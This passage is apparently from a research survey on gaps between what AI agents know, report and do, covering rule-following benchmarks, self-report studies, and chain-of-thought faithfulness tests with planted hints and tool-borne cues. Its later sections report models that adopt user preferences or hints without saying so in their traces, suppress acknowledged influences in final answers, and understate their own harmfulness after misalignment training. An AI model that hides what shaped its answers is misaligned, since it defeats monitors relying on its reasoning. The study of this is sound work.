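Depending on the model, agents identified the rule but failed to carry it out in 53–69% of all cases, and succeeded after a wrong answer in at most 6%. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, answered every robot question correctly but completed 5.9% of the robot tasks.

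Liu, Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is execution, which is convincing for the robot. In one run, GPT-6 Astra had to load four coloured blocks into a box in a set order. It identified the order, picked up the right block first and lowered it into the box, but the block did not settle into its place. After several attempts to grasp it again, the agent reported that it could not correct the position and gave up. GPT-6 Astra gave up in 76% of its failed robot runs, which suggests that it usually recognised that it had not satisfied the rule.

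The results on the computer tasks are less clear. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 48.6% of the tasks under each of two rule versions and in 75.7% under the third, with the same goal and starting situation. Trouble with clicking and typing could explain that gap only if some rules take more work to apply than others. Some do. In Minesweeper, finding the safe cell nearest a corner is easier than finding the one with the lowest sum of neighbouring clues. But models also did worse with rules that went against their usual behaviour. In the number-sliding game 2048, they followed a rule to maximise the score far more often than a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. An agent that picks the corner rule from a list and then plays for points resembles Ryle's chess player with his memorised maxims.

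The 6% figure may understate how common implicit understanding is, because the test gave it little chance to appear. GPT-6 Astra answered only four of its 162 questions wrongly, so at most 2.5% of its cases could have combined success with a wrong answer (the bottom-left cell). The success rate among cases with a wrong answer would be more informative, but measuring it requires questions hard enough to produce many wrong answers. Multiple choice makes wrong answers less likely, since the agent only has to recognise the rule. If agents had to state the rule in their own words, some of the successes in the top-left cell might move to the bottom left.

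### Matching the questions to the action

In Task2Quiz, an agent that did poorly on the tasks could still do well on the quiz, because the quiz covered far more than the tasks required. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* proposes even broader questions, about an environment's global structure and about what would happen if things were different. Broad questions are a good test of whether an agent has a general picture of its world, but they don't help much in finding out why it took a particular action.

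The studies also differ in how the agent gets its knowledge. An ICLWorld agent receives the rule before it acts, so its score on the question does not depend on how well it performs the task, whereas a Task2Quiz agent has to discover the facts by moving around. If it gets stuck early, it sees less, and the correct answers to its quiz change accordingly. Finally, an ICLWorld robot agent must judge distances from camera views and move two arms precisely, which explains how it can know the rule and still fail so often. In a text adventure, the agent acts by typing commands, and the main difficulty is planning.

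Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, give a formal test of whether a set of questions covers what an action needs. Take a group *S* of situations in which the correct answers to all the questions are the same. Let *G(s)* be the set of correct actions in situation *s*. The questions are sufficient for that group only if at least one action is correct in every situation:

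```
⋂ G(s) ≠ ∅,  taken over all s in S
```

Suppose an experimenter asks an agent only whether it is holding the key and whether its last command worked. Both answers can be "yes" whether the locked door is to the east or to the west, but the right move is different in each case. If the agent answers both questions correctly and then makes a wrong move, that doesn't show that it failed to use what it knew, because it may not have known where the door was.

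Li, Krishnan and Padman asked 18 systems separate questions about the facts and the next action, using 19,663 situations from games, customer service, web browsing and other agent work. Seventeen of the systems choose from a list of actions without writing any reasoning. The other, the reasoning model GPT-6.1, got all the facts and the action right in 84.4% of situations. It got all the facts right but the action wrong in 9.9%, at least one fact wrong but the action right in 4.0%, and at least one fact and the action wrong in 1.7%.

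That 4.0% looks as small as the corresponding cell in ICLWorld, but it means that GPT-6.1 still chose a correct action 70% of the time when it got a fact wrong. Many of those facts probably had no bearing on the action. For example, an agent can be mistaken about what it is carrying and still be right to open the door. A success is evidence of implicit understanding only if it depends on the fact that the agent got wrong. ICLWorld comes close to meeting this condition, because agents without the rule almost always fail.

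Li, Krishnan and Padman also generated situations in which the facts they asked about did determine the correct action. Some models could read every fact from the log and chose perfectly when given only the facts, but their accuracy fell by 20–45 percentage points when they had to read the facts from the log and then choose. A simple program that combined the models' own answers about the facts chose correctly in 96–100% of cases. These models knew each fact the decision required but failed to combine them, which is a real failure of the kind in the top-right cell.

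Habit can also put a model in the bottom-left cell, where the answer is wrong but the action is correct. In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models which tools a task required, and separately recorded which tools they used. Models answered wrongly but acted correctly in 0.3–4.8% of cases on tasks that required outside tools, and in 3–39% on tasks that required none. The 39% came from the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, which often said that it needed a tool and then managed without one. A model that seldom calls tools will act correctly whenever no tool is needed, whatever it understands about the task. The 39% may reflect such a habit rather than an implicit grasp of the model's own abilities, because on tasks that did require tools, the same model named the right ones and then failed to use them correctly in 44% of cases.

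### Understanding produced by the question

Questioning an agent can also create the understanding it is meant to detect. If someone asks the payments agent why it created the key before the retry loop, the agent can reread its code and work out a textbook explanation, even if it had copied the line without understanding it. Ericsson and Simon made the same objection to asking people for their reasons.

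The quiz prompt in Task2Quiz gives the agent its history or stored memories and tells it to answer from them. An agent that explored without any sense of the layout could therefore work out the directions afterwards. ICLWorld asks its questions in separate branches so that they can't help the agent with the task, but the agent could still work out the rule when it sees the answer options, perhaps by comparing each one with the video. Some of the agents that "identified the rule but failed to carry it out" may have identified it only in the branch where they were asked about it.

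Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, describe three small examples that could each be explained in two ways. In one, a model moving through a grid walked into a wall, although it correctly reported, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. It may have registered the wall and failed to use the information, or it may have checked for a wall only because it was asked.

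One control is to give the same log to another model that took no part in the run. If that model answers equally well, the answers show what a reader can learn from the log and are no special evidence about the agent that acted. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) counts a model's report on its own state as genuine introspection only if it is more accurate than what another model can produce from the same text. Models often fail such tests. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict how they would behave in different situations, for example how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw records of their own past behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they did. Claude Sonnet 4, predicting their behaviour from the same records, reached 0.28. In *Would this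 change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on data about a second model's behaviour predicted that behaviour as well as the second model did after the same training, though earlier studies disagree about whether models have an advantage in predicting themselves.

Those experiments concern models' knowledge of themselves, and neither Task2Quiz nor ICLWorld includes an outside reader. Even if an outside reader did as well as the agent, that would not show what the agent had understood while acting, because both might understand the world equally well.

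Another control is to take away the log before the quiz and leave the agent only the notes it made before it knew the questions. The memory systems in Task2Quiz come close. With one of them, Mem0, DeepSeek's quiz score fell only from 54.3% to 52.4%, which suggests that rereading the full history was not essential. But the agent also used Mem0 while playing, and its task success fell from 63.8% to 43.3%, so it probably saw different things. A cleaner experiment would let the agent play with its full history and remove that history only for the quiz. This would still underrate an agent that understood the layout but took poor notes.

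An experimenter can avoid questions by changing the world so that the agent's next action depends on the fact being tested. After the agent has fetched the apple several times, the experimenter could block its usual route and see whether it goes straight to the other door or starts searching again. To measure the effect of asking, the experimenter could question half of the agents before they act and leave their answers in the context. If those agents succeed more often than the rest, answering gave them something they lacked or weren't using. To run this comparison, ICLWorld would need only a third branch, in which the agent answers the question and then does the task.

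Li, Krishnan and Padman gave the systems the correct answers to their factual questions along with the situation. This raised accuracy by at most 7 percentage points for all but two of the systems. In a simulated household, no set of facts added more than 5 points for a fast model called JEV, but giving it the next sub-goal added 16. JEV mostly had the facts it needed but had trouble choosing the next sub-goal, which questions about those facts would not have revealed.

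## Models asked to put a learned rule into words

ICLWorld agents received their rule before they acted, and they almost never succeeded after giving a wrong answer about it. A model that learns a rule from training examples is more likely to follow it without being able to state it, because nobody put the rule into words. Ryd and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*. They fine-tuned two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, by continuing their training on new problems paired with answers but no reasoning, so the models had to learn to do the work within a forward pass. The researchers then asked the models for the rules and for the reasons behind their answers.

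### Four tasks learned without written steps

The easiest task was to put four to eight numbers in increasing order. It served as a baseline, since the models had almost certainly met sorting before. The most informative task was a lookup in two tables. One table gives a number for each Greek letter, the other gives a colour for each number, and the model has to name the colour for a pair of letters. For example:

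```
Table 1:   alpha = 17    beta = 4      gamma = 9
Table 2:   5 = green     8 = yellow    13 = red
Question:  beta, alpha
```

The answer is red. The model has to look up 4 and 17, subtract the smaller from the larger, and find 13 in the second table. The prompt doesn't mention subtraction, so the model can learn that step only from the examples. The tables are random and change every time (alpha may be 6 in the next example, and 13 may be blue), so memorised answers don't help. A model that keeps naming the right colour must therefore compute the difference, or something equivalent to it. This means experimenters know exactly what a correct explanation should contain, which is rare.

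Ryd and colleagues also invented a game, Hot Square Capture, which the models could not have read about. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and moves it one square up, down or sideways. Half the squares are "hot", in a checkerboard pattern, and a piece can capture only when it moves off a hot square. For example, White can capture Black by moving from b2, which is hot, to b3, but not by moving from b3 to b2. The last task was to give the first move of the solution to a chess puzzle.

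After a model answered, the researchers asked it to justify the answer. For every task except chess, they also asked it to explain the rules in a separate conversation. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, judged the replies.

Accuracy rose on all four tasks during training. The models' reasons did not improve on the game or on chess, and the rules they gave for the game did not become more correct. The models usually made something up. In one explanation, whether a move was valid depended on whether the square between the two pieces was hot. Ryd and colleagues concluded that models cannot give a correct reason for what they have learned to do silently, with sorting as a partial exception. Even on sorting, the models sometimes claimed to have sorted the numbers alphabetically.

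The researchers then trained both models on Hot Square Capture by reinforcement learning and let them write freely before each move. Both learned to play, but their reasoning was incoherent or illegible, and neither could state the rules afterwards. Llama began to give wrong rules, while gpt-oss-20b kept writing that it did not know the game, so anyone relying on its text would have wrongly concluded that it could not play. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the models to develop readable reasons. But the silent training had already shown that the models could learn the game without writing anything, so they did not need the text. A reader of the post also pointed out that writing "I know the rules" would not have earned a model more reward.

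### Other explanations for the failures

Some of the apparent successes were guesses. In a variant of the lookup task, the models had to add the two numbers. They often stated this rule correctly after training, but Ryd and colleagues later found that they had guessed it about as often before training. Increasing order is likewise an obvious first guess for a sorting rule, and a model asked to justify its answer has the sorted list in its context.

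In some of the failures, the model may not have learned a rule it could state. The models learned the tasks narrowly and often did notably worse on slight variations, such as inserting a number into a list that was already sorted. Hot Square Capture has only 480 positions in which the researchers worked out the best moves, and 86% of them are draws with perfect play. A model might do well there without representing hot squares, either by learning positions one at a time or by keeping its distance from the other piece. Such shortcuts wouldn't work in the lookup task, because its tables are random.

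Training can also damage the ability to explain. The chess training lasted much longer than the rest, and the models became worse at talking coherently about chess and tended to answer questions with moves. The researchers had mixed in ordinary question-and-answer data to prevent this; without it, the models completely lost the ability to explain their moves. The chess result could therefore mean either that the models have no access to their reasons or that they have largely stopped talking about chess in sentences.

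Another reader objected that both models were small and that reasoning models might do better. Ryd and colleagues agreed that more models were needed, but noted that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. Later experiments support the objection about size.

### Traits and weights that models can report

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, none of which described it, and then asked the models about it. The models could describe what they had learned, an ability the researchers called behavioural self-awareness. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts the example of a model that had learned to write insecure code and could state, "The code I write is insecure".

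Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, ran three of Betley's set-ups on open-weight models. In the first, a model learns to prefer gambles to safe payments, and in the second, it learns to write code with security holes. In the third, a game called Make Me Say, the model has to get a person to say a chosen word, such as "ring", without using the word or giving away its aim. The researchers then asked each model whether it preferred risk or safety, how secure its code was, or which of ten words was its target in the game.

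The models described themselves correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 82% of those about code, and 72% and 68% for two target words. Guessing probably explains little of the code result, because a model would not normally call its own code insecure. When Bozoukov and colleagues altered a coding model with what another copy had learned from gambles, it gave the insecure-code answer only about 20% of the time.

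A model's description of itself can also change when further training changes its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them more harmful in general, and then trained them on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But the corrective training lowered the self-ratings more than the measured harmfulness. In the trivia models, self-rated harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. Most of this gap came from the smaller models.

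These traits are broad enough to name in a word or two. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for numbers. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with its own type of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. A random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute determined his choices:

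```
score of a condo = w1·a1 + w2·a2 + w3·a3 + w4·a4 + w5·a5
```

Here each *a* is the condo's value on one attribute, rescaled so that the five are comparable, and each *w* is that attribute's weight. Macbeth always takes the condo with the higher score. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights. Since the weights were random, Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not use common sense to guess his preferences.

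Plunkett and colleagues used each model's choices between new options to estimate the weights it had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The estimated and reported weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, which had not learned the preferences, gave reports almost unrelated to the learned weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01).

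Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences that the experiment had not instilled, with GPT-4o's correlation rising from 0.46 to 0.71. The best result that Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80.

An accurate report does not show how the model arrived at it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning may, as a side effect, have trained the model to give the right weights without introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, credit the study with the most careful controls in this literature but raise the same possibility, that the model retrieves a stored fact about its preferences and does not monitor the decision itself. This matters less for explicit understanding than for faithfulness, since a person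 who remembers a correct rule can state it without watching themselves apply it.

Models do much worse at describing behaviour that nobody has deliberately instilled. Blandfort and Pawar showed 12 models the exact questions from behavioural tests and asked how they would respond. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with the models' own behaviour, compared with 0.28 when the models predicted what "capable AI agents in general" would do. Asking models about themselves therefore didn't improve accuracy, and it made them understate harmful behaviour. The fine-tuning experiments instil large, distinctive changes, which may be easier to report than the ordinary differences between assistants.

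### Why some learned rules can be reported

The best evidence on this comes from *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026), which repeated the experiment with Macbeth and the other characters by training Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new weights accurately. The reports of the models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

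Size was not enough either. In a tuned version of the largest model, the choices became accurate long before the reports did:

| Training steps | Match between choices and target weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At 1,000 steps, the model followed a rule it could not state, but at 3,000 steps it could state the rule. Between these points it received more choices to learn from but no training in reporting. An experimenter who stopped at 1,000 steps would have missed the change.

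Atkinson and colleagues traced the difference partly to where in the network the model stored the preferences. They undid the fine-tuning a few layers at a time and noted when performance collapsed. The later version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. Since information moves only upwards within a forward pass, a preference stored near the top may arrive too late for whatever process puts knowledge into words. To test this idea, they took a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report its weights after ordinary fine-tuning, and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. The model then reported its weights much better. Training only the later layers didn't have this effect.

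They also measured which of the fine-tuned components mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets were more alike in models that reported accurately (an average similarity of 0.34, against 0.08 in the others), as one would expect if the same stored preference drove both. But the scores for the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't be used to tell whether a given model's report is trustworthy. In another family, Gemma 4, only the larger of two models produced accurate reports, and only in some training runs. Its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor.

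These results weaken the conclusion one can draw from Ryd's experiments. Llama 3.1 8B is as small as models that could not report even five weights, so it may not have failed because the rules were complex. Training may also have stopped too early or stored the rule in the wrong place.

The type of rule probably matters too, because in Bozoukov's experiment a model with only 9 billion parameters described its taste for risk perfectly. Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced nearly all of the fine-tuning's effect by adding one fixed vector, a list of numbers, to the model's internal activity on every input. A constant push towards risk can make both the gamble and the word "risk" more likely. The lookup task instead needs a calculation whose inputs change every time. A fixed vector might switch on the model's existing ability to subtract, but to explain the rule, the model would still have to name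 the steps in order.

A reader of Ryd's post offered a related explanation. A model can learn a behaviour as a trait of the assistant character it plays, or as a bare pattern in the data. Plenty of text describes people who like risk, so a model that learns to pick gambles can infer what sort of character it is playing. Very little describes people who convert symbols into numbers and subtract them, so a model that learns to do this has little basis for such an inference. This explanation is speculative, but it also fits Plunkett's experiment, where each set of preferences belonged to a named character.

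The questions also differed in difficulty. A model choosing between "secure" and "insecure" is given the words in the question, and Plunkett's models only had to fill in numbers beside five named attributes, whereas Ryd's models had to produce the whole rule. The lookup model might do better if asked whether it had added, subtracted or multiplied the numbers, but the experimenters would then have to measure how often an untrained model picks subtraction.

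Finally, some models may already know the rule they learned and mainly need practice in reporting it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-awareness unreliable and describes a method for training it. Researchers take many fine-tuned versions of one model, each with a known change in behaviour, and train a single add-on that makes every version describe its own change. They then attach the add-on to a version they did not use in training. The gains from practice in Plunkett's study also suggest that a model can have the relevant information and still report it poorly.

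The failures involve patterns that a model has seen only as examples, such as a habit it acquired through reinforcement learning. They give little reason to think that code agents could not explain idempotency. The models learned that concept from text that explains it, so they have the words to describe it.

### Rules that agents work out as they go

An agent can also discover a rule during a run, in which case the evidence is in its context and available to reread. Models that state such rules better also tend to use them better. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), the rank correlation between stating the hidden rules well and playing efficiently was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people.

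*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Yibo Liu, November 2026) measured how much of this knowledge survives in a written note. Liu built 56 small worlds with hidden rules and invented names. In one, the agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The states of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) show how the agent must set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move. If the agent takes too long, the game ends. The agent has to work out both the rules and the goal from what happens when it acts.

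Each attempt, or life, earns between zero and five marks. The starting position changes between lives, so memorising a route doesn't help, but knowing a rule always does. Each world also has a note of at most 300 characters that states all its rules. The six models averaged 1.1 to 2.2 marks without help and 4.6 to 5.0 with this note. They could therefore act on the rules when given them, and 300 characters were enough to state them.

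For all six models, a single agent that played eight lives and kept its full history did better than a chain of eight agents that each played one life and passed on a 300-character note. After eight lives, the chain had reached the level that the single agent reached after two and a half to four. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from its history was not passed on through the notes.

To find out where the loss arose, Liu added two intermediate conditions. In one, each new agent received the complete record of screens and actions from all earlier lives instead of a note. In the other, each agent still received only 300 characters, but the writer of the note could consult that complete record. An ordinary writer had only the previous note and its own single life. The total loss then splits exactly into three parts:

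```
changing agent        = one agent with its history − new agents with the record
compressing once      = new agents with the record − notes written from the record
compressing repeatedly = notes written from the record − notes written from notes
```

Liu ran all of these conditions with three models, using the ten worlds in which each had lost the most. The figures are average marks lost per life over the last four lives:

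| Model | Changing agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6 Astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 2.03 |

Replacing the agent with a new one reduced performance little or not at all, and new GPT-6 Astra agents did slightly better than the one that had been there throughout. Repeated compression caused most of the loss for the two stronger models. Writing each note from the full record recovered 70% of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82% for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, which was worse at summarising a long record.

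The 70% and 82% figures are probably somewhat too high, because Liu chose worlds in which the chains had done badly. Some of those chains will have been unlucky, so new runs would tend to score better under any condition. Across all 56 worlds, notes from the record still recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that GPT-6.1 Sol lost, or about 61%.

Telling the writer to revise the old note, or to keep a record of what it had confirmed and ruled out, recovered little or nothing. Allowing ordinary notes 1,500 characters instead of 300 did help, raising GPT-6.1 Sol's average in its ten worst worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, perhaps because a longer note has room for observations that are still unexplained.

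Liu's explanation is that the writers had not worked out the rules. A writer who has seen one life may not know which observations matter, and whatever it leaves out is lost to later agents. The notes support this. Each GPT-6.1 Sol note kept 89% of the facts that the previous note had stated correctly, but supplied only 14% of those that were missing. The chain lost 0.03 marks in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, and 1.01 marks in worlds that the single agent took more than four lives to solve or never solved.

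That explanation accounts for the loss from repeated compression better than the loss from compressing once. When the record was compressed once, the writer of the note had the same record as the agents that played from it, and all the rules would have fitted in the note. Yet the agents with the record scored 0.7 to 0.9 marks more than those with the note. They may have acted on regularities that the writer did not put into words, which would be implicit understanding. Or they may have worked out the rest of a rule while playing, by comparing what they saw with earlier lives. An experimenter could separate these possibilities by asking each agent to state the rules after reading the record but before its first move, then checking whether it acts from the start on rules it left out.

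## Influences on an answer that the trace leaves out

The agents in Liu's experiment may have acted on regularities missing from the notes, but Liu could not check this without knowing which regularities they had used. Planted-cue tests avoid this problem by adding a cue that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes, the experimenter knows that the cue helped cause it and can check whether the trace mentions the cue. Maier used a similar cue with people when he set the cord swinging.

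### How a planted-cue test works

The usual version has four steps.

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the cued option.
4. Count how many of their traces acknowledge the cue.

```
acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the cue
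                       -------------------------------------------------
                       all answers that switched to the cued option
```

Suppose a model answers 500 questions, and the cue changes 100 of its answers to the cued option. If 30 of those 100 traces acknowledge the cue, the rate is 30%. The rate excludes the other 400 questions, including those where the model had already chosen the cued option without the cue.

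Models also change their answers by chance. If 20 answers moved to the two remaining wrong options, about ten each, then about ten of the 100 switches would probably have happened without the cue. Those ten traces had no influence from the cue to mention, so excluding them gives a corrected rate of 30 out of 90, or 33%. If a model ignores the cues, there are no switched answers to examine, so its rate is undefined.

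### Hints in multiple-choice questions

Most recent work starts from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers added six types of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two benchmarks of academic knowledge. According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), when a hint changed the answer, the trace acknowledged it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

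Young then tried the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each type of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed 10,276 answers, or about 29% of those given with a hint. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) ran a similar test on GPQA with two smaller models.

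| Model | Study | Influenced answers whose trace acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young (lowest of 12) | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | Jia and colleagues | 54.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Jia and colleagues | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young (highest of 12) | 89.9% |

The low figures from 2025 are therefore not typical of reasoning models. In Young's data, a model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgment rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged sycophancy hints, which suggest that someone favours an answer, more often (53.9%) than hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%).

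Comparisons between studies are rough because researchers disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. They may disagree, for example, about a trace that names the professor and then argues for B on other grounds. Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three methods and got overall acknowledgement rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On sycophancy hints, some of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance.

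Whether the observer reads the chain of thought or only the final answer makes an even larger difference. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and systematically suppress it when they answer. A more innocent explanation is that an answer to an exam question normally gives reasons for the chosen option rather than an account of how the writer chose it. Either way, an agent log that contains only remarks to the user is likely to omit many influences that the full chain of thought would show.

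### When using the cue takes several steps

A hint that names the answer is so easy to use that the model can pick up the letter B within a forward pass, without needing to write about the professor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore argued in August 2025 that results with easy hints provide little evidence about harder reasoning.

METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer, and had an automated monitor try to detect when they used the clues. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), if a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell that the model had used it.

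Suppose a question asks for the year of an obscure Roman law and includes the clue that the year equals 4,871 divided by 23, rounded down, plus six. A model that can't do this calculation internally has to write it out in its trace. Anyone who finds long division there will know that the answer did not come from historical knowledge.

METR's standard is less demanding than Anthropic's because the model's text only has to reveal the clue's influence, not acknowledge it. METR's finding is therefore about monitorability more than faithfulness, and is compatible with the low rates in the table. It also covers only clues that the model needs written steps to use, and a more capable model may need written steps for fewer clues.

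*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also draws on METR's work for the point that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do well. It cites Levy and colleagues' proposal to treat the chain of thought as a computational state outside the model rather than as a message to a reader. On that view, it is natural for the text to include the long division and omit the professor. The paper also cites evidence that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, so a lot of the text may be unnecessary. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports the results of planting errors in the written reasoning to see whether the rest of it followed them, and concludes that the text's effect on the answer depends on how difficult the task is.

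Zaman and Srivastava raise a different objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that the hint test confuses an incomplete trace with an unfaithful one. A transformer's computation is spread over many components at once, so any account of it in sentences has to leave things out. They tested models on questions that required several steps of reasoning, and in some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned the hints much more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning.

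This objection is partly convincing, because a trace that works through a question properly may be accurate about everything it includes even if it omits a nudge from a professor. But if the nudge decided the answer, the omission matters a great deal to a reader who wants to know whether the model could have answered on its own.

### Cues that arrive through an agent's tools

Most of what an agent reads comes from its tools, such as file readers and search, so hints in a user's question may not represent well what influences it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues in both user questions and tool outputs.

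Their scenarios have no single correct answer. One is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The cue reveals one of the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics, or a sceptical or deferential attitude to claims. It can be explicit (a summary that states the preference) or implicit (raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model has to infer it). The same text appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. The dataset has 5,000 samples with cues and 100 without.

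Gema and colleagues also set a stricter condition than mentioning the cue. A trace can mention that the user is a conservative and then lean conservative throughout, without ever recording a decision to do so. They looked for a stated intention to tailor the answer. One judge model read only the trace and looked for this intention, and another read only the answer and decided which side it took. They then calculated how often an answer followed the preference without the trace recording the decision:

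```
unverbalised adoption = F × (1 − V)

F = share of answers that follow the preference
V = share of those answers whose trace records the decision to follow it
```

If half of the answers with a cue follow the preference, and 60% of those have a trace that records the decision, the remaining 40% are unverbalised adoption. That is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20% of all answers with a cue.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than from the user, and less often when the cue was implicit than when it was explicit. Every model was also more likely to adopt a cue without saying so when it came from a tool, by between 3 percentage points (Gemma 4-E4B) and 21 (Qwen 3.5-27B). Among the five largest models, the gap ranged from 6 to 17 points.

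The models could usually understand the cues. When Gema and colleagues asked 11 of them to identify the preference from the material alone, each was right more than 80% of the time. The difference between explicit and implicit cues also remained when the researchers compared cues the models had rated about equally clear.

Part of the gap between user cues and tool cues may still come from how the test defines following a cue. Each scenario appears in two versions, with the cue pointing to opposite sides. A model that ignored the cue and always took the same side would count as following it in one of the two. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only cases in which the model did not commit to a side without a cue, but they could not rule out coincidence in any single case. Across all models, answers followed explicit cues from users 58% of the time and implicit cues from tools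 43% of the time. If tool cues have less influence, more of the apparent matches are coincidences, and in those cases a trace that records no decision is accurate. OLMo 3.1-32B, which had the largest gap in recorded decisions, also seldom followed tool cues.

The result for implicit cues may be consistent with METR's, which applies only when the model needs written steps. Models mentioned a preference less when they had to infer it from a browsing history than when they could read it in a summary, even though inferring it takes more work. But inferring a person's politics from a few emails may still fit within a forward pass, and slanting an answer does not require a long chain of dependent steps.

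Gema and colleagues also used a system prompt that told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and user cues in seven models and widened it in four. In GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models, the traces recorded more of the decisions based on tool cues. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces recorded fewer of the decisions based on user cues. Liu, Liu and colleagues didn't ask RACE-Bench agents to explain their concepts, but these results suggest that adding a line to the prompt to request this would have mixed effects. More reasoning effort doesn't reliably help either. It made the two GPT-OSS models less likely to adopt a cue without mentioning it in the trace, but made no detectable difference in DeepSeek V4 Pro.

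Finally, they measured how much the traces help a reader. GPT-5.6-Luna read the transcripts and scored how far each answer had been tailored to a preference. Its success is measured as the probability that it scores a randomly chosen answer that followed the cue above one that did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the trace, it reached 0.71 to 0.73. Compared with seeing only the context and the answer, this was an improvement of 0.01 to 0.02 for user cues and no detectable improvement for tool cues. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained a little from the trace in all four conditions.

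These cues were preferences, and the experimenters wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it. Nobody knows whether the same gap exists for patterns in code. If it does, the payments agent's log would be unlikely to show that the agent had copied the key's position from the refund function in the next file.

### Models asked about an influence afterwards

An observer who can't find the cause of an answer in the trace might ask the model for it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested how well this works when the cause is a thought in the model's own trace. They asked three open-weight models for lists that almost always include a particular entry. Lists of the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, for example, included Einstein more than 99% of the time. They then inserted a thought at the start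 of the model's reasoning and let the model continue. Some thoughts were extreme, such as avoiding Einstein out of hatred for humans, and others were plausible, such as avoiding him because propagandists had misused his name.

Both had a large effect. After an extreme thought, the expected entry still appeared in 26% of DeepSeek-R1's lists and about 8% of those by Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. The content of a model's trace can therefore change its answer. Hao and colleagues then asked why the targeted entry was missing, for example, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

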